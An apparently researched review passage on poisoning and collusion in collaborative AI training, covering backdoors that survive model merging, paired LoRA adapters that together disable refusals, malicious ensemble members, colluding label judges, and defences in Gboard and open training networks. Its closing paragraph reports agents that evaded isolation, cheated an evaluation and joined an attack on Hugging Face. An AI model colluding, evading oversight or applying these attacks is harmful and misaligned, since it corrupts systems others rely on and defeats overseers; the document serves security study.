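Blagoev and colleagues argue that only the malicious share matters, so two malicious nodes out of eight are equivalent to one out of four. That is true if the two insert the same phrase, but if they inserted different ones, each phrase would appear in only half as many answers. Colluders therefore gain from agreeing on a phrase, but the main experiments had a single malicious node, so they did not measure this gain. They also kept the attacker active throughout, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect persists after an attacker stops.

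### Two defences and the attack they miss

The first defence requires all nodes to have identical models. Each node runs every answer it receives through its own model and checks whether each token was among the 50 most likely at that point. Honest answers pass because the nodes generate text only from the top 50. The check stopped the text and code attacks because the phrase and the library import included tokens outside the top 50. It didn't stop the maths attack, because an honest model also ranks "5" among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Nodes could tighten the check by sharing the random numbers they use to generate text, so that others could reproduce each answer exactly, but Blagoev and colleagues did not test this.

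The second defence also works when the nodes have different models. A separate language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judges each answer, and rejected answers get a reward of zero. This stopped the text and code attacks completely. The maths attack succeeded for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned the false equation.

The delay is surprising, because the judge accepted only 1.5% of poisoned maths answers in a separate test. GRPO's advantage formula may explain this, because it amplifies the judge's rare mistakes when the attacker controls a whole group of answers. If one of the attacker's 12 answers is accepted and the other 11 receive no reward, the accepted answer has an advantage of +3.3. At an acceptance rate of 1.5%, at least one of 12 answers would pass about 17% of the time.

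The next table shows how many answers different judges accepted. The honest answers were correct solutions from the maths dataset.

| Judge | Poisoned maths | Inserted phrase | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasons before deciding | 7% | 38% | 83% |
| 14B, reasons before deciding | 2% | 4% | 75% |
| 14B, decides at once | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 32B, reasons before deciding | 1% | 37% | 96% |

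The judge used in the experiments rejected a quarter of good answers. This slows honest training and is more than the slight increase in errors that the paper describes. The largest judge was much worse at catching the inserted phrase, often because it focused on the maths and ignored irrelevant text. The nodes also could not use the models they were training as judges, because those models were rewarded for solving problems but not for spotting bad answers, and came to accept everything.

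Neither defence stopped the length attack. The long answers came from the model itself and contained no errors, so they passed both checks. The researchers suggest limiting the length of answers, which would limit the attack's effect but could also cut off honest answers to hard questions. None of the four attacks was adapted to the defences. An adapted attack might, for example, add text that persuades the judge to accept an answer.

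### Backdoors that survive merging

People can also combine language models after training by merging their parameters. If several parties have tuned the same base model for different tasks, each tuned model differs from the base by a "task vector". The simplest method adds these vectors, usually scaled down, to the base model. The merged model can then do all the tasks without further training.

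Merging models weakens an ordinary backdoor, as averaging does in federated learning. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had a backdoor that made it output a fixed word whenever its input contained a trigger. An ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time before merging and never afterwards.

The attack makes the backdoor strong enough to survive. The attacker trains one copy of the base model on clean data and another on poisoned data from several tasks. The difference between the two copies mostly represents the backdoor. He randomly sets some entries of this difference to zero, keeping large ones more often than small ones, and enlarges the rest to compensate. He then doubles the result, for the same reason that an attacker scales up an update in model replacement, and adds it to the base model. Finally, he trains that model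 for a useful task so that people will want to download it.

The backdoor worked 100% of the time when the task vectors were simply added, and 92% to 97% of the time with three more elaborate merging methods. It also affected the tasks from the honest models. The merged model was about three percentage points less accurate than a clean one on the attacker's own task and at most about one point less on the others. Yuan and colleagues report that fine-pruning and two defences that run while the model is in use didn't help much. Only one party has to be dishonest, and it doesn't need to know which other models the victim will merge or how.

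### Two safe adapters that are unsafe together

Colluders can also divide an attack between two adapters so that neither is harmful alone. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained one adapter to imitate Shakespeare's style and another to solve maths problems. Each step of training combined three goals:

- With only the first adapter active, the model should do its task and refuse harmful requests.
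- With only the second active, the same should hold for the other task.
- With both active, the model should answer harmful requests and still handle ordinary ones.

A simplified example shows how two safe changes can be unsafe together. Suppose a model refuses a request if a score is above zero, and a harmful request scores +1.0. If each adapter lowers the score by 0.6, the model still refuses with either adapter alone (+0.4) but answers with both (−0.2). Ding's measurements fit this example, since each adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely, but not enough to weaken the model's refusals.

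The table shows the share of harmful requests to which the model gave an answer that a classifier judged harmful. The requests come from HarmBench, a safety test not used in training.

| Model | No adapter | Style only | Maths only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

Merging either adapter with an unrelated programming adapter didn't have this effect, so the danger comes from the particular pair. On Llama 3, Ding found that a single openly harmful adapter had a success rate of 52.5%, compared with 60.5% for the pair, so dividing the attack mainly helps to hide it. A third adapter raised the rate to 65.4% and a fourth didn't raise it further. Each extra adapter also makes it less likely that a user will install the full set.

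Two tools that inspect an adapter's parameters failed to identify the colluding adapters. A website that hosts 10,000 adapters could test each one alone, but testing every pair would take about 50 million tests. A user who merges adapters needs to test only the combination they intend to use. This attack requires no trigger, so testing that combination with ordinary harmful requests would expose it. Adding a trigger would make the attack somewhat less general but would also make this test much less useful.

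### Malicious models in a mixed group

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, compared four ways of combining models under similar conditions. A router can send each question to one model, models can exchange text, they can combine their scores for each next token, or their owners can merge their parameters. The researchers tested two methods of each kind on ten datasets. Each group had five honest versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and the researchers then added a malicious model of one of four kinds:

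- a model with instructions to give wrong or harmful answers
- a model whose internal activations the researchers shifted towards malicious behaviour while it was answering
- a model trained on wrong or unsafe answers
- a model trained by reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed

The last two could take part in all four arrangements, and the first two only in routing and text exchange. On average, the malicious model lowered reasoning scores by 7.12% and safety scores by 7.94%, but the harm varied greatly by arrangement. In the worst cases, the two routers lost 35% and 22% on average, because a router that picks the malicious model uses its answer alone. Debate lost 5% and feedback exchange lost 7%. The system that averaged the models' next-token scores had no overall loss, since the malicious model was only one of six.

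Instructing a model to act maliciously lowered average scores by only 3% to 4%. Reversed rewards lowered the routers' scores by 12%, and shifting activations did the most damage overall. Many of the group experiments described earlier gave attackers only instructions, so a specially trained attacker might do more damage than those experiments showed.

Results varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. The score on one of the two safety tests fell by 22%, which implies that the other rose by about 6%. Scores also rose in three of eight tests with models from different developers. Adding a sixth model changes a group even if that model is honest, and malicious models can still give good answers in areas their training didn't affect. To isolate the harm, researchers would have to compare the group with one whose sixth model is honest.

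One merging method also showed no average loss. It adds a model only if doing so improves accuracy on test questions, and the malicious model usually failed this check. The other method lost up to 8%. A backdoored model could pass an accuracy check, however, and the backdoor in *Merge Hijacking* survived every merging method in that paper's main test.

With five malicious models, scores fell by 88% on a safety test, 59% on school maths and 52% on a test of truthfulness. Yang and colleagues also found that similar malicious models did more harm than diverse ones. The researchers did not tell the models to coordinate, but the result suggests that attackers do more damage when they share an aim.

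**Removing suspects.** The researchers tested defences only for routing and text exchange. One defence uses an outside supervisor that scores the models' first answers and disables the lowest-scoring ones. The other has no supervisor. Instead, the models vote on which of them look suspicious, or the router considers its second choice as well as its first. The abstract reports that supervisors recovered 95.31% of the original performance on average, but the introduction gives 96.8%. A later passage puts the version without a supervisor 4.5 points lower. The average for the two supervisors and the version without one would then be 95.3%, so the abstract's figure probably covers all three.

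Recovery was weaker where it mattered most. On one safety test it averaged 89% and fell to 75% in the worst case.

### From a panel's labels to a trained model

Colluders on a panel that labels training data could corrupt the next model without contributing parameters or answers. If the labels show which of two responses is better, developers can train the model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A wrong label therefore trains the model to favour the worse response.

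*BadJudge* (2025) poisoned the training data of language models that act as judges. With a rare word as the trigger, poisoning 1% of the data produced a success rate of 98.8% against a judge that compared pairs of responses. In another test with paired responses, a rare word raised the success rate from 22.5% to 95%, but less conspicuous triggers, based on writing style or sentence structure, lowered it.

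A manipulated LLM judge can bias models trained on its labels. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attacker who changed only a judge's written criteria. Models trained with DPO on that judge's labels adopted its bias, even on subjects that the changed criteria did not cover. Dishonest human labellers can have a similar effect. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack in which an annotator reversed some preference labels and made the trained model write longer responses. It also cites the PoisonBench benchmark, in which small amounts of poisoned preference data changed the behaviour of many models.

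All these cases involve a single judge or labeller, or poisoned data with no panel. No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when a model is trained on labels from a panel with colluding judges. The claim that colluders can corrupt a model this way is therefore an inference from separate findings that colluders can change a group's decision and that models learn from bad labels.

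Suppose such a panel has five judges, and each honest judge picks the better response 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all five are honest, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If two collude and always vote for the worse response on a chosen topic, they get a majority whenever at least one of the three honest judges makes a mistake, which happens 49% of the time. If the topic makes up 2% of 100,000 comparisons, collusion raises the number of wrong labels on it from about 120 to about 980.

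Wrong labels on this topic alone would then make up about 1% of the whole dataset, and the colluders would look like normal judges on the other 98% of comparisons. Poisoning 1% was enough in *BadJudge*, but that attack used a rare trigger word and trained a judge, so we can't infer from it what these labels would do to a model trained with DPO. A direct test would be to train one model on the colluding panel's labels and another on labels with the same number of random errors. If only the first model changed its behaviour on the chosen topic, the cause would be the colluders' coordination and not just the number of wrong labels.

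## What deployed systems show

Almost all the attacks described so far were simulated with tens to thousands of clients. Google trains models for its keyboard, Gboard, on millions of phones, and its engineers have published detailed accounts of the process. These accounts deal with privacy, but they also show what an attacker who controlled some of those phones could do.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard trains separate models for different languages and countries. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of them, which suggest the next word or rank possible words as someone types. The models are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Training took 430 to 3,600 rounds, with at least 6,500 phones in each.

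The paper documents three protections:

- Each phone clips its update, and the server adds random noise. All of Gboard's neural next-word models had this protection by 2023, and Google made it compulsory for later ones.
- After contributing, a phone has to wait two to six days before it can contribute again.
- Two models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower.

In the published algorithm, the phone does the clipping and runs the timer that enforces the wait. This is enough to protect the privacy of honest users, but an attacker who has broken into a phone could skip both steps unless the server enforces them too.

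An attacker who only feeds false text to the app can't skip the clipping, so the privacy guarantee also limits poisoning. It restricts how much one phone's data can change the probability of any outcome of training, including a model with a backdoor. Xu and colleagues state the guarantee as a number, ρ. By a standard inequality, k colluding phones can change the probability by at most

k · √(ρ / 2)

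The strongest guarantee in the paper is ρ = 0.25, for a US English model. With this guarantee, one phone can change the probability by at most 35 percentage points, and two phones by at most 71. For three phones the formula gives a limit above 100, which is no guarantee. Three phones among millions would probably have no effect in practice, but the proof doesn't exclude one.

### Moving the training off the phones

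*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that Gboard now trains models. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, instead of computing model updates. The server then trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, secure hardware that hides the data even from the operator and runs only programs that Google has published. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that such hardware might play a larger role.

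For a Japanese model, the old system received contributions from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them. Both systems used 6,500 phones per round.

Daly and colleagues assess privacy and don't test poisoning, but the new design limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who controls a phone can't choose its update or skip the clipping, because the server computes and clips the updates. The attacker also can't adapt the phone's data to the current model, because the phone sends the data before training starts. Model replacement and most of the other strong attacks in earlier sections therefore wouldn't work in their original form, though an attacker could still upload false text.

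The old system also favoured phones that were often available, such as ones an attacker keeps always plugged in. Overall, 24% of phones contributed to the Japanese model. If all of an attacker's phones had contributed, an attacker with 0.01% of the available phones would have had about 0.04% of the contributors. The new system used every upload equally often.

Secure hardware could also filter out suspicious clients without showing their data to the operator. But attackers could read any published rule that compares clients and design their data to pass it. The system does let an operator keep a step secret if that step processes each user's data separately.

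Daly and colleagues gave an English model from the new system to users on 3.5 million devices and compared them with users of the existing model on another 3.5 million. They looked at typing speed and how often people changed words, among other measures. A model with a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase would probably pass this test.

### Hospitals and banks

Much less detail is available about federations of organisations. Daly and colleagues mention a project that trains on hospitals' medical records and another that detects fraud with data from banks, but don't say how many members either has. The hospital example is a 2024 research competition on outlining tumours. The fraud project, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), includes code for generating data, which suggests that at least some of its transactions were artificial.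 Neither is clear evidence of a system in routine use. Shejwalkar and colleagues do list one bank, WeBank, as having adopted federated learning to predict credit risk.

### "Back to the Drawing Board"

In a 2021 paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues challenge the belief that a few malicious clients can ruin a federated model. They set ceilings on the share of malicious clients, 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, and argue that exceeding them on phones would be expensive. An attacker would have to buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, or infect other people's, then avoid Android's security checks and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

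This argument is strongest for criminals who want money. A government or political group that wants to influence a keyboard's suggestions might accept the cost.

The experiments simulated 34,000 clients for handwriting, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 5,000 for shopping records, with 25 to 50 clients in each round. All the attacks were sabotage. The table shows the model's accuracy under plain averaging, as reported in the paper's introduction.

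| Data | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Losses of nine or ten points don't fit the paper's claim that plain averaging is highly robust. The paper also contradicts itself, because a later passage gives the losses on handwriting as about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning. The 0.01% share means little for the photographs, because it equals a tenth of one client.

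The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one point when a realistic share of clients was malicious. Even when that share was 1%, the loss usually stayed below one point. In a longer test, in which 0.1% of clients attacked for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough to protect large federations from sabotage, and that limiting how much data each client can contribute defends effectively against data poisoning.

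### How many phones is 0.01%?

The earlier figure of 100,000 phones for 0.01% assumed an app with a billion installations. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that Gboard had already passed that number. But an attacker who targets one model needs only a share of the phones that train it. The next table uses Xu and colleagues' estimates.

| Model | Phones | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
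| Portuguese (Portugal) | 830,000 | 83 | 830 |
| German | 3.24 million | 324 | 3,240 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 1,660 | 16,600 |

At $25 each, 83 phones cost about $2,100. The attacker would still need the skill to break into them and make them pass as Portuguese users' phones, but almost anyone could afford the hardware. Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling is therefore more convincing for Gboard as a whole than for its smallest models.

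The number of clients in each round also affects robustness. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that plain averaging is robust because most rounds contain no attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients includes an attacker, compared with almost half of rounds of 6,500. They found that model poisoning was more effective against plain averaging in larger rounds, which makes clipping more important for a system like Gboard.

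### Objections to the optimistic view

**Small groups.** Shejwalkar and colleagues tested groups of 50 organisations in which some customers supplied false data, and found that the false data had no effect even with plain averaging. They attribute this to the large number of honest organisations or customers. A federation of ten banks would have fewer of them. They did not test an organisation that manipulates its own updates, because they consider contracts and criminal liability a sufficient deterrent. But contracts don't prevent several honest members from downloading the same poisoned dataset, a threat that Zhao and colleagues studied in language models.

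**Fake identities.** Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps out Sybil identities, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it adopts federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their results don't show that operators who haven't followed it are safe. They cite a news report that Facebook closed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows how cheap accounts can be. Passing a check that requires a genuine phone should cost much more.

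The experiments on sabotage did not test backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one with 0.01% of clients, but under a schedule that favoured the attacker. In BackFed, IBA's optimised triggers got past clipping, but a tenth of the clients were malicious, 1,000 times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Neither result shows that an attacker could plant a backdoor in Gboard. A more informative experiment would test optimised triggers with 0.01% of clients malicious, thousands of clients per round, and Gboard's settings for clipping and noise.

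### Open networks that train language models

Some companies invite strangers to help train language models, so they can't rely on contracts or on a phone maker's security checks. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths and programming problems. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, but outsiders only generated answers, which the company's own machines checked and used to train the model. The company reports that generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as training, so outsiders did most of the computing.

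According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the network checks contributions in several ways:

1. As the contributor's model writes an answer, the software records a compact fingerprint of its activations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator runs the text through the correct model and compares the results, up to 100 times faster than writing the answer took.
2. The validator looks at how probable each token was, to catch contributors who let a smaller model write the answer.
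3. A formula chooses each contributor's questions, so nobody can pick easy ones.
4. The validator checks that the rewards contributors report are within set limits.

If a file fails validation, the network rejects it, penalises the contributor and removes them from the pool. Contributors can't outvote the validators, no matter how many contributors collude.

These checks are mainly meant to catch contributors who want payment without doing the work, and a poisoner might get past them. A poisoner could insert a phrase into a correct answer and run the proper model over the altered text, so that the fingerprints match. The model would assign the inserted tokens low probability, but ten tokens are only 0.25% of a 4,000-token answer and might not stand out. Checking that a reward is within limits also doesn't show that the answer deserved it.

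The training method offers some protection. Each question comes with a target length, and the reward drops by 0.0003 for every token above or below it, so a correct answer that is 2,000 tokens too long gets 0.4 instead of 1. This penalty should weaken the attack in "Hail to the Thief" that submits very long answers, which both defences in that paper missed.

Validators save time by checking only a random sample of the files, so an attacker benefits from using Sybil identities. Suppose validators check 10% of files and recognise every poisoned file they check. A single contributor would get an average of nine poisoned files accepted before being caught and removed. Fifty identities that each sent one poisoned file would get an average of 45 accepted. The penalty for failing a check therefore has to make new identities expensive.

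Gensyn runs a more open network, RL Swarm, in which participants exchange answers and each trains their own model. No central trainer decides which answers to use. Blagoev and colleagues, who are researchers at the company, proposed the two defences described in the previous section. In a summary for the company's blog, they report that comparing answers with one's own model caught only about 20% of the altered equations. They also write that they could not successfully use a language model as a judge on programming tasks, although their paper reports that the judge stopped the code attack. These are laboratory results, and the summary doesn't mention whether RL Swarm uses either defence.

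### Reported incidents

Google's two technical papers on Gboard report no backdoors or colluding phones, but they don't describe any search for them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that there were none. If Google had a 5% chance of discovering and reporting any particular backdoor, and 20 of its models each contained one, there would still be a 36% chance that it reported none. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against severe sabotage, because users would notice if their keyboard stopped making sensible suggestions.

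An operator could get better evidence by attacking its own system. It could use a few hundred of its own phones to try to plant a harmless backdoor in a model it doesn't plan to release, then check whether the backdoor appears and whether the usual tests detect it.

Direct evidence shows that LLM agents can coordinate on a large scale outside experiments on collusion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a July 2026 evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, and the incident did not involve corrupting a jointly trained model.
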